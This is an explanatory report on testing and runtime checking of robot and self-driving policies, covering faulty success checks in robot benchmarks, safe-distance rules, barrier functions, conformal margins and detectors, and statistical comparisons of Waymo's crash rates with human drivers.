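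The programs that decide whether a simulated robot succeeded can also be wrong. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, used AI models to look for disagreements between these programs and the written instructions in three benchmarks, and confirmed 61 defects in 49 of 142 tasks. Forty of the defects let an unfinished task pass. In one task, which required placing a computer mouse on a stand, the program recorded a success as soon as the gripper received the command to open, while it still held the mouse 21 centimetres above the stand. The other 21 defects caused correct work to fail. Repairing the programs changed up to 9.1% of the verdicts on a policy.

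Song and colleagues found these defects by staging incomplete attempts and unusual but valid ones. Before trials on a real robot, a team can test its rubric the same way by arranging a few such outcomes by hand and checking that evaluators score them as intended.

### Policies inside learned video models

Some researchers now test robot policies inside learned video models, much as carmakers do with world models. Wan and colleagues describe two examples. In VeoEval, a policy runs in a simulator based on the video model Veo, under normal conditions, unfamiliar conditions and conditions chosen to provoke failures. A person judges each generated video. In GigaWorld-1, people rate generated videos on a four-level scale that covers task success and realism, and a model trained on their ratings scores the remaining videos.

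As with other simulators, the main risk is a missed failure, such as a mug that stays in the gripper in the video but would slip in reality. A person who watches only the video may not notice the error. Automatic judges also make mistakes. Song and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the best failure detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Paired real trials could correct a video model's bias, as they do for other simulators, if the model's results agree well enough with the real ones. Badithela and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

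### Success rates and injuries

Task success is a poor measure of how often a robot would hurt someone. The Toyota study mainly measures success and the share of steps completed, RoboArena ranks policies by preference, and LIBERO counts successes. Gao and colleagues treat safety as a separate dimension and warn that it can conflict with autonomy, because fewer interventions may mean that a robot went without help it should have had.

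Measuring injury rates through trials of whole tasks is also slow. If a team recorded no injuries in 1,800 trials, the true rate could be as high as one in 600, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an arm that makes 200 handovers a day would injure someone every three days on average. If the evaluators stood behind a barrier, the trials would provide almost no evidence about handovers. Even showing with the same confidence that the arm wrongly lets go of a mug at most once in 10,000 handovers would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

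Near-harm is more common than harm and therefore easier to measure. Suppose the gripper presses on a dummy hand above the force limit in 6 of 300 trials. The Wilson interval is 0.9% to 4.3%, so the team can reject the policy if the highest acceptable rate is 0.5%. The team can't calculate an injury rate from this result, because it doesn't know how many such contacts would injure a real hand.

For the dropped mug, engineers can test the force-sensor rule on a rig that pulls on the mug with known forces thousands of times a day, including pulls that stop halfway, and records every premature release. They can then run a smaller number of complete handovers to check that the rule still works when the policy moves the arm.

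## Checking planned motion while the machine runs

The force-sensor rule in the mug handover is a small runtime monitor, because it can keep the gripper closed whatever the network outputs. A self-driving car can have a larger monitor that checks each planned path before the car follows it. Monitors can catch some failures that testing missed, but only if their own assumptions hold. They also create a new hazard, because they can stop a machine that was working correctly.

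### Planner, checker and fallback

The usual arrangement runs in a short cycle:

1. A learned planner proposes a path for the next few seconds.
2. A separate checker tests the path against a few conditions, such as a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead.
3. If the path passes, the car follows the first part of it. Otherwise a fallback takes over, which might use the planner's second choice, brake in the lane or pull over.
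4. New sensor readings arrive and the cycle starts again, often ten times a second.

Control engineers call this a Simplex architecture, after a method for upgrading control software while a machine runs. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to one family of checking rules, cites Simplex alongside Certified Control, a newer design for cars.

The checker can be far simpler than the planner, so engineers can prove properties of it that they could not prove of the network, and the proofs still hold after they retrain the network. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue for rules partly because, with purely statistical evidence, changing one line of planning code would mean collecting all the test miles again.

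The checker has to reject a bad plan while the fallback can still work. If a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead of the car at 40 km/h, the fallback has to start braking within 0.7 seconds. In that time, the car must detect her, plan its motion, check the plan and switch to the fallback.

### What independence requires

If the checker uses the same list of detected objects as the planner, it will approve a path through a pedestrian whom the detector missed. Running the two on separate computers protects against a crashed processor, but both computers still receive the same wrong list.

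Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect each object. Suppose each of two subsystems fails in one hour out of 100,000. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred has a common cause, such as fog, both fail about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. The paper's target is one death per billion hours, so meeting it depends mostly on how rare common causes are.

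A simpler way to get some independence from the planner is to give the checker raw lidar readings and have it detect only whether something solid is in the way, which doesn't require recognising a pedestrian. Engineers can test this independence by deleting an object from the planner's input and counting how often the checker still rejects the path. They should also compare the cases that the planner and the checker each miss when tested separately.

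Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but its earlier description of its foundation model, published in December 2025, lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the World Decoder, which also generates the car's path. The validation layer is also partly learned. It may have other inputs that Waymo has not described, but an outsider cannot tell from the published accounts whether one error in the foundation model could cause errors in both the path and its validation.

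### When stopping is dangerous

Suppose a checker wrongly rejects a plan at 72 km/h, and the car brakes at 8 m/s². A driver following 20 metres behind at the same speed takes one second to react, brakes at 6 m/s², and hits the car at 36 km/h. If the fallback had braked at 4 m/s² instead, the driver would have come no closer than about 14 metres. A graded fallback is therefore better than a single emergency stop, with hard braking reserved for obstacles that the checker detects with high confidence.

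False alarms also add up. At ten checks a second, a car makes 36,000 checks an hour, so even one false alarm in 100,000 checks means an unnecessary intervention every 2.8 hours. Requiring two alarms in a row removes many of these but delays the response by a tenth of a second, in which a car at 40 km/h travels 1.1 metres.

Stopping is a poor response on a railway crossing or in a smoky tunnel, but a fallback that always brakes in its lane may stop the car there anyway. The fallback needs its own hazard list and its own tests, which should start from the awkward positions the planner might leave the car in.

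### Safe-distance rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses five rules of careful driving as formulas: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

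For a car following another, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. During that time, the rear car might accelerate at up to $a$. Afterwards it brakes at $b_r$ or harder, while the front car brakes at up to $b_f$.

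In one example, two cars travel one behind the other at 20 metres per second. The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². While responding, the rear car covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop, while the front car needs 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres.

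The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions uses induction over time. Two cars cannot collide unless the gap first becomes unsafe. At that moment the rear car must begin its response, and the formula guarantees enough room to finish it. Once the gap is safe again, or the car has stopped and later sets off with a safe gap, the same argument applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to check the result for motion along the lane, and carried the proof over to Python code that can run in a simulation.

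The guarantee is only as good as the numbers that go into it:

| Assumption changed | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 62.6 m |
| The rear car can always brake at 6 m/s² | 23.9 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 68.2 m |

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the rule allows for only 8, a rear car 43.2 metres behind that responds in the slowest permitted way hits it at 23 km/h. A developer could avoid this by assuming that any car might stop instantly, but the required gap would be too long for traffic to flow normally. Even 43 metres is more than two seconds of driving, and on a busy motorway another car will move into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values the rule assumes. This seems right, since a developer that sets its own has an incentive to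 choose values that keep its cars moving.

RSS also aims only to keep the car from causing a crash. It cannot prevent all injuries, because a car hemmed in on all sides cannot stop others from hitting it. The rules assume that the positions and speeds they are given for other vehicles are correct, so an error in perception can make an unsafe gap look safe.

### Reachable sets and control barrier functions

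A reachable set contains every position that a road user could get to within a given time, under stated limits on speed and acceleration. The checker computes this set for each moment of the plan and rejects the plan if the car would overlap with it. The checker doesn't need to predict what the road user will do, because their actual position will be in the set as long as they stay within the limits.

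The difficulty is that the sets grow fast. Consider a car passing a pedestrian who stands beside the road and might walk into its path at any moment. With response time $\rho$, braking $b$, speed $v$ and car length $L$, the time between the last point at which the car could still stop for her and the moment its rear bumper has passed her is

$$t = \rho + \frac{v}{2b} + \frac{L}{v}$$

A five-metre car travelling at 30 km/h, with a one-second response and braking of 6 m/s², takes 2.3 seconds to cover its stopping distance plus its own length. No other speed makes this time much shorter. A pedestrian walking at 2 metres per second covers 4.6 metres in that time. A checker with these assumptions would therefore never let the car pass anyone standing within 4.6 metres of its path, which rules out driving on most city streets. Halving the response time reduces the distance only to 3.6 metres.

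Developers therefore add assumptions, for instance that a pedestrian facing away will stay on the pavement for the next second. Each assumption makes the car more useful but weakens the safety guarantee. For hidden areas, developers can program the checker to act as if somebody is standing just out of sight, which would force the car to slow down beside parked cars even if its planner had never learned to.

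A control barrier function limits the car's commands gradually instead of accepting or rejecting a whole plan. Engineers choose a function $h$ of the car's state that is zero or more when the car is safe, and require

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

so that $h$ may shrink quickly while it is large but can't fall below zero. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at distance $d$, with brakes that manage $b$, one choice is $h = d - v^2/2b$, the room left over after a full stop. The highest acceleration that the condition allows is then

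$$b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $b = 6$, $\alpha = 1$ per second and a speed of 10 metres per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the obstacle | Spare room $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 11.7 m | +1.0 m/s² |
| 15 m | 6.7 m | −2.0 m/s² |
| 10 m | 1.7 m | −5.0 m/s² |
| 8.3 m | 0 m | −6.0 m/s² |

The filter passes the planner's command through unchanged if it is below the limit. Otherwise, it substitutes the limit, so the car slows progressively with no abrupt handover.

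On a wet road where the brakes manage only 3 m/s², the car needs 16.7 metres to stop. At 15 metres from the obstacle, it can no longer stop in time, but the filter still calculates a margin of 6.7 metres and commands gentle braking. Finding a suitable $h$ is also much harder for several moving vehicles, or for an arm with seven joints, than for one car and one obstacle. Developers sometimes train a network to supply $h$, but they must verify that network before they can claim a guarantee.

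### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction takes its safety margin from the forecaster's own record. Suppose a team has 199 recorded cases and has measured, in each, how far the forecast of a pedestrian's position two seconds ahead was from where she went. It wants a margin that fails in at most 5% of new cases:

1. Sort the 199 errors from smallest to largest.
2. Compute (199 + 1) × 0.95 = 190.
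3. Use the 190th smallest error as the margin. If it is 1.4 metres, the checker keeps the car out of a circle of that radius around each forecast position.

This works because a new error, if it comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 190th smallest recorded error only if it is among the ten largest of the 200, which has a probability of 10 in 200. This holds regardless of how the forecaster works or how its errors are distributed.

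The 5% is an average over all cases. In 1,000 encounters, the margin might fail for 19 of 950 people who walk along the pavement and for 31 of 50 who step out from between parked cars. The overall failure rate is still 5%, but the margin fails for most of the people who step out, and they are the ones who need it. The team can fix this by calibrating the margin separately for that group, if it has enough recordings of them. The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 199 calibration cases, the true failure rate of any one margin is usually between about 2% and 8%.

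A margin set for a single moment does not cover a whole path. If each of eight time steps has a 5% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 40%. A team can avoid this by ranking the largest error from each recorded path and setting the margin from that ranking. Stricter targets need far more data. A target failure rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 recorded cases, and with that minimum, the margin is the largest error among them.

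The guarantee may not hold when behaviour changes. If the recordings come from cars with human drivers and the new planner leaves smaller gaps, pedestrians may hurry or turn back more often, making the old prediction errors a poor guide to the new ones. Adding the margin can also change how the car drives and how people respond. The team should recalibrate on logs from the car as it now drives. Some versions widen the margin automatically after each failure, but this restores the guarantee only on average over a long period and does not protect the person involved in that failure.

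### Learned detectors and trajectory scorers

Some detectors look for unfamiliar inputs, for example by measuring how far the network's internal vectors lie from those of the training data, or how much several copies of a model disagree. Such a detector might flag an overturned lorry, but it can also flag a harmless new billboard and fail to warn that the planner is about to make a mistake on an ordinary street. Other detectors are trained on recorded failures to predict new ones, and may miss failures unlike those in the recordings.

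Both kinds need a detection rate, the share of coming failures that raise an alarm in time, and a false-alarm rate, the share of safe cases that raise one. Because failures are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. In this invented example, a detector judges a million minutes of driving, 100 of which lead to a failure.

| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
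|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90 of 100 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Strict | 50 of 100 | 100 | 33% |

The sensitive setting suits a gentle response, such as slowing by 10 km/h, but an emergency stop needs a setting closer to the strict one. The same choice applies to monitors that compare a model's written reasoning with its path.

A trajectory scorer judges the proposed path as well as the scene. He, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVer*, trained a small one on 14,000 NAVSIM scenes with 16 good and bad paths for each. It estimates whether a path needs correcting and, if its estimate passes a threshold, shifts the path in the direction of what a human driver would have done. It takes 80 milliseconds per path on a high-end graphics card. On NAVSIM's first version, it raised the overall scores of all four planners tested:

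| Planner | Overall score | Collision term | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 89.0 | 98.2 → 98.3 | 94.7 → 94.2 | 82.2 → 84.1 |
| AdaThinkDrive | 90.3 → 90.9 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 95.2 → 94.5 | 84.4 → 87.3 |
| ELF-VLA | 91.0 → 91.5 | 98.9 → 98.7 | 96.0 → 95.7 | 85.3 → 87.2 |
| DrivoR | 93.7 → 93.8 | 99.0 → 99.0 | 96.7 → 96.6 | 90.0 → 90.1 |

He and colleagues present DriveVer as a safety check, but their results don't show that it makes driving safer. Most of the gain came from the progress term. The time-to-collision score fell slightly for every planner, and the collision term got worse for two of them. These differences are small enough to be partly noise, and the safety terms barely changed on the benchmark's second version.

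DriveVer's corrections may also be too small for emergencies. If the predicted direction has a length of one, like its training target, a correction can move each point on the path by at most half a metre. But a plan that brakes half a second too late can end more than five metres too far forward. The paper reports no detection or false-alarm rates. DriveVer's image encoder is adapted from the one in the DrivoR planner, so the two may miss the same objects, which makes DriveVer a poor independent check on that planner.

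### Checks for robots

Speed and separation monitoring is a safe-distance rule for robots. The robot must stop before a person walking towards it can reach it. With walking speed $v_h$, robot speed $v_r$, response time $t_r$, stopping time $t_s$, stopping distance $d_s$ and a margin $c$ for sensor error, the smallest allowed distance is

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + c$$

Suppose a person and a robot arm move towards each other, the person at 1.6 metres per second and the arm at 1 metre per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to respond and another 0.3 to stop, travelling 15 centimetres as it brakes. With a safety margin of 20 centimetres, the required separation is 1.09 metres. If the arm slows to 0.25 metres per second and can then brake to a stop in 0.1 seconds, the required separation falls to 56 centimetres. A conventional controller can therefore slow the arm as someone approaches,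 whatever motion the VLA commands.

This rule would forbid a handover altogether, so for contact the controller switches to force limits. In a simple model, the peak force when an arm hits a hand is

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the hand and $\mu$ combines the two moving masses. With a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and a combined mass of 0.57 kilograms, a collision at 1 metre per second produces 206 newtons. If the limit is 140 newtons, the arm may move at no more than 0.68 metres per second near the hand. The limit says nothing about what the gripper is holding. Hot coffee scalds at any force, and a knife cuts at a much lower one.

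These controllers protect people but do not detect when a task is going wrong. A failure detector for a VLA might read the model's internal vectors, check whether successive action chunks contradict each other, or use a vision-language model to check whether the mug is still in the gripper. The best detector in the benchmark that Song and colleagues cite has a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which could mean that it catches 77% of failures and wrongly flags 23% of successes. If four of 200 daily handovers would fail, a detector with those rates would catch about three of the failures and interrupt about 45 successful handovers. An alarm after the gripper has opened comes too late, so a test has to count only the alarms that leave time to act.

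The fallback for a robot holding hot coffee is to stop moving and keep its grip. Interventions can also disrupt the policy. If the controller slows the arm halfway through a chunk of actions, the next images show the arm away from its planned position, which the policy's training data may never have included. Engineers should therefore run hardware trials with the monitors switched on.

In 2026, NVIDIA introduced Halos for Robotics, a package that combines a computer, safety-certified software and inspection services. James (2026) reports in *Nvidia First to Roll Out Full-Stack Safety System for Physical AI* that the humanoid robot maker Agility is the first adopter. NVIDIA says Halos sends hardware errors to a dedicated safety microcontroller. This catches a failing chip, but not a control policy that makes the robot drop an object it is holding.

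### The dispute over end-to-end driving

An end-to-end system turns sensor data into driving commands with a single network. Waymo argued in August 2026 that such a network alone is not enough for driverless service. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". Waymo's validation layer checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Axios points out that strict standards would also favour the company with the longest head start.

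Wayve had already argued the opposite. Its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Reuters in a July article by Shirouzu that hand-written safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations that nobody foresaw. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says that combining rules with a learned system can produce "the worst of both worlds". But he also says that more data alone will not eliminate hallucinations, and that the architecture has to be safe by design. Wayve's network produces a map of safe paths as it drives, so the company objects to hand-written checks rather than to checking itself.

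NVIDIA develops end-to-end models but does not rely on them alone. It pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks", according to its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, and describes its guardrails as deterministic and rule-based. Turing Post reports a similar account from NVIDIA's Ali Kani, in which a classical safety stack runs in parallel with the learned one.

Axios groups the trucking company Waabi with Wayve and Tesla, but Waabi calls its own system "verifiable" and, elsewhere, "fully interpretable". In an early interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Waabi dismissed black-box systems as unfit for commercial use, much as Waymo does now. Tesla uses only cameras and an end-to-end network. TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, citing Electrek, puts Tesla's driverless total at 380,000 miles, against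 some 220 million for Waymo. Tesla's miles are too few to draw firm conclusions about serious crashes.

Waymo therefore has by far the larger record, but it covers the whole system, including lidar, radar, detailed maps and remote staff, so it cannot show how much the validation layer contributes. Waymo has not said what its safety bar is, how far end-to-end systems fell short of it, or how often the layer rejects a plan. Wayve points to successful tests in hundreds of cities, which are good evidence that its model adapts to new places but do not provide a failure rate. Nissan, which plans to use Wayve's system, told Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into it". Waabi has published a voluntary safety self-assessment, *A Scalable Approach to Safety* (2023), and offers regulators access to its simulator, according to FreightWaves' *Waabi CEO sees success in simulation*. That access could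 be more useful than any of these companies' statements if regulators use it to run their own tests.

A more direct test is to remove the check and measure what changes. When the Lao Siji team removed its hand-written speed rule, at-fault front collisions rose about fivefold in simulation. This result covers only one rule and one fairly small model, but it is better evidence for a simple separate check than anything Waymo has released. It doesn't answer Wayve's objection, which concerns strange situations that no rule anticipates. To answer that, a developer would have to run the same planner with a hand-written checker, with a learned checker and with no checker, on scenes the rule writers had not seen, and publish the number of collisions and needless stops for each.

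## Measuring safety on the road after release

After release, a developer can compare its predictions with what happens on the road. But even the largest driverless fleet has hardly driven far enough to measure its death rate, and after each software update it is unclear which earlier miles still count as evidence about the current software.

### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose a fleet has $r$ deaths per mile on average, and that they happen independently. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-rn}$. Setting this to 5%, as for the robot trials, gives the 95% upper limit on the rate:

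$$e^{-rn} = 0.05, \qquad r = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

RAND, a US research organisation, applied this to automated cars in 2016, using a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet needs about 275 million miles without a death. Each death raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | Upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed |
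|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 5 | 10.51 | 965 million |

A fleet that is only slightly safer than human drivers must drive many more miles to show it than one that is much safer. If its true death rate is 20% lower, it would have about 44 deaths over 5 billion miles, where human drivers would have 55. That is roughly the smallest gap that would be unlikely to be due to chance.

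Software changes make the problem worse. Waymo's fleet drove 50.7 million miles without a human driver between April and June 2026, so at that pace 275 million miles would take 16 months. If the company replaced its driving model every two months, each version would drive about 34 million miles. Driving that far without a death would only show that the death rate is below 8.9 per 100 million miles, which is eight times the human rate.

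Pooling the versions gives more miles but can hide a bad version. Suppose earlier versions drove 250 million miles with 0.67 injury crashes per million, and a new version has driven 20 million with twice that rate. The pooled rate rises only to 0.72.

### Counting human and automated crashes alike

US operators of driverless cars must report crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order, which until June 2025 covered even the lightest contact. Human drivers often don't report their crashes. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so a recorded human rate of 2.0 injury crashes per million miles corresponds to a true rate of about 2.0 / 0.68 = 2.9.

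The crash rates for automated and human-driven cars also have to use the same unit. Waymo gives the example of two human-driven cars that each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had a crash after 100. A company knows only its own cars' miles, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the first figure as the benchmark would make an automated fleet look much worse than it is.

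Crash rates also depend on the roads driven, so Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, uses crash records from the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Adjustments like these can change a result substantially. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examined one manufacturer's claim that its more automated vehicles had a 43% lower crash rate than its less automated ones. After the study controlled for differences such as road type and driver age, the rate was only 10% lower.

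Two further differences favour robotaxis in the comparison. They are newer than the average car, and they often drive empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. To account for vehicle age, a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for recent human-driven models. Waymo's injury claims were still 90% lower. As for empty cars, Waymo points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes.

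### Waymo's figures to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo publishes the pedestrian counts below; the other counts and the intervals are calculated from its published rates and reductions. The intervals do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
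|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

Chance can't explain reductions this large, and the benchmark would have to be wrong by a factor of five for there to be no reduction. The figures include every crash, whoever was at fault. The benefit varies by type of crash. At intersections there were 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404, but front-to-rear injury crashes were only about half as frequent as expected for human drivers, at 88 instead of 169. There were 9 airbag deployments in head-on crashes where 13 were expected, which is not a significant difference.

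Waymo's crash figures combine all its software versions, but subtracting the edition that ended in March 2026 from the latest one gives a rough view of the newest software. The latest quarter added 27 injury crashes and no serious injuries in 50.7 million miles. That is 0.53 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.71 before, so there is no sign that the newest software is worse. The improvement may be luck, since the interval for the quarter's rate runs from 0.35 to 0.77, and late corrections to older reports could also affect the subtraction.

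### The insurers' analysis

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, made an independent comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from 977 incidents that operators of driverless cars had reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed about a quarter, for instance because the car was on private property or a person was driving. They then read the description of each remaining incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three had to agree.

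The researchers answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of 736 incidents, 64 of which involved Waymo cars without a human driver. These cars drove about 50 million miles and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This is a reduction of 68%, with an interval of 60% to 75%. The result depends on judgement, but the researchers were cautious and included 39 "maybe" crashes in the 64. Counting only the other 25 would give a reduction of 88%.

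The 68% covers all crashes that someone might report, while Waymo's 82% covers injuries. For injuries, the institute found a reduction of 81%. Waymo told Claims Journal (2026) that this confirmed its own earlier figure of 79%, from its first 56.7 million miles. The percentages do agree, but the rates behind them are far apart:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's figures | Institute's figures |
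|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Human drivers in San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |

Waymo counts nearly every alleged injury, whereas the institute left out cases such as a person who complained of pain and then walked away. Unlike the institute, Waymo also adds unreported crashes to its human crash rate and gives more weight to busy streets. Adding unreported crashes would raise the institute's human rate from 1.49 to 2.19. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of streets, although the years and the mix of cities also differ.

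The San Francisco benchmarks differ by a factor of five. The institute's figure is probably too low for a comparison with Waymo, because it covers the whole urbanised area, where driving is easier than in the dense centre that Waymo serves. Even without Waymo's location adjustment, Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 69% below the corrected overall rate of 2.19 and 64% below the corrected rate for San Francisco. Waymo's rate is therefore lower with or without the adjustment, but the exact size of the difference depends on how well the adjustment reflects the streets Waymo serves.

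Among the large cities, San Francisco also had the smallest reduction in the institute's count of all crashes, at 35%. Missing police reports may explain part of this. More than half of the recorded human crashes there involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes were never recorded. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate but was based on only two crashes.

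These results do not settle whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in the institute's data were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time. Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, but the row for zero deaths no longer applies to it because, in January 2025, a speeding car hit stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a significant result and publishes no separate comparison for deaths. The results also apply only where Waymo has driven, which Quartz (2026) describes as pre-mapped urban roads.

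### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

There are no comparable figures for these companies. US rules don't require operators to report mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. The institute found ten Zoox crashes that someone might have reported to the police, but calculating a crash rate also requires mileage. The Chinese operators don't publish crash counts that outsiders can compare with mileage and a matched human benchmark.

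The distances in press reports still show the most these companies could claim. If Zoox had driven its 3 million miles without an injury crash, the upper limit on its injury crash rate would be 1.0 per million miles, somewhat below the institute's rate of 1.49 for human drivers. For Tesla's 380,000 driverless miles, the limit would be 7.9, about five times the human rate.

Teoh and colleagues want operators to report mileage every month, broken down by place and by whether a person was supervising. They also warn that reading crash descriptions one at a time will become unworkable as fleets grow.

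### A simulated human driver as the benchmark

A developer needs a model of a careful and competent driver to hold a car to that standard. Waymo (2026) announced such a model, ReD (Reference Driver), in June. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications*, describes the research behind it. Three of the seven researchers work at Delft University of Technology and four at Waymo.

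The model simulates a driver's reaction in short time steps:

1. It estimates another vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast it appears to grow. Very slow growth goes unnoticed, as it does with people.
2. It predicts many possible paths for that vehicle, and favours those that obey traffic rules until the vehicle breaks one.
3. It adds up "surprise", a measure of how badly the current plan now fits the driver's aims, such as avoiding a collision, staying in lane and keeping up speed.
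4. When the total reaches a threshold, it samples a limited number of new plans and chooses the best. Moving a foot from one pedal to the other takes 0.2 seconds.

In one simulated run, the car ahead starts to brake at 0.8 seconds. The model detects the braking at 1.4 seconds, its measure of surprise reaches the threshold at 2.0, and it begins to slow at 2.2. Detecting the braking and gathering enough evidence to respond take up 1.2 seconds of the 1.4-second response time.

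The researchers adjusted the model's settings by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that crosses the centre line. They then tested it with the same settings in a third situation, which they had not used for fitting, where a car turns right into the driver's path. The human data for each of its two variants came from 26 drivers in a simulator. The model avoided most collisions in the variant where the drivers did and often crashed in the other, and its median reaction times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of the drivers'. It matched people less well when an oncoming car came only partly into the lane, typically steering at least half a second later than they did.

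This is a serious test for a model of human behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the behaviour is "careful and competent", because the model's settings reproduce what people in a simulator did, including their crashes. In one version of the oncoming-car scenario, most of the participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. Letting the model consider ten times as many plans reduced that to 52%. A regulator could reasonably choose either version of the model as the standard. A robotaxi that crashed in 60% of such runs would pass under the 82% standard but fail under the 52% one, so a developer that chooses the setting also chooses how hard its own test is.

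A benchmark that begins when the danger appears can also miss faults in the driving that led up to it. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone. Teoh and colleagues note that the child had minor injuries and that the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating. Waymo said that its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6, and that according to its model an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That estimate may well be right for the last second, but a careful driver who saw children and parked cars outside a school might already have been going more slowly. Waymo says ReD can represent such anticipation, but the published tests cover sudden conflicts with one other vehicle and no pedestrians, so they don't show how well it would do so in this case.

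Outsiders can check these objections because Waymo has released the research code, though only for non-commercial use. The model would be a stronger benchmark if an independent body fixed its settings before anyone scored a car against it.

### Failures that crash rates miss

A fleet can break an important rule for months without affecting its injury rate. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. In Austin, school bus cameras recorded Waymo cars illegally passing a stopped bus about 20 times in one autumn. Nobody was hurt, so none of these events is among the 183 injury crashes.

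Waymo attributed the problem to its software, changed it, and in December filed a recall of just over 3,000 vehicles. For a driverless fleet, a recall is usually an over-the-air software update. The school district provided an outside check on this one by recording further violations after the update. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

A test of such a repair would naturally count encounters with buses. If a car has met 300 stopped buses and waited for all of them, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 1%, but that limit is too high when children are crossing. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure, as with the mug handovers. Nearly all of these would have to be simulated, and the rest staged with real buses, seen from the side, from behind and from a driveway that the bus partly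 blocks.

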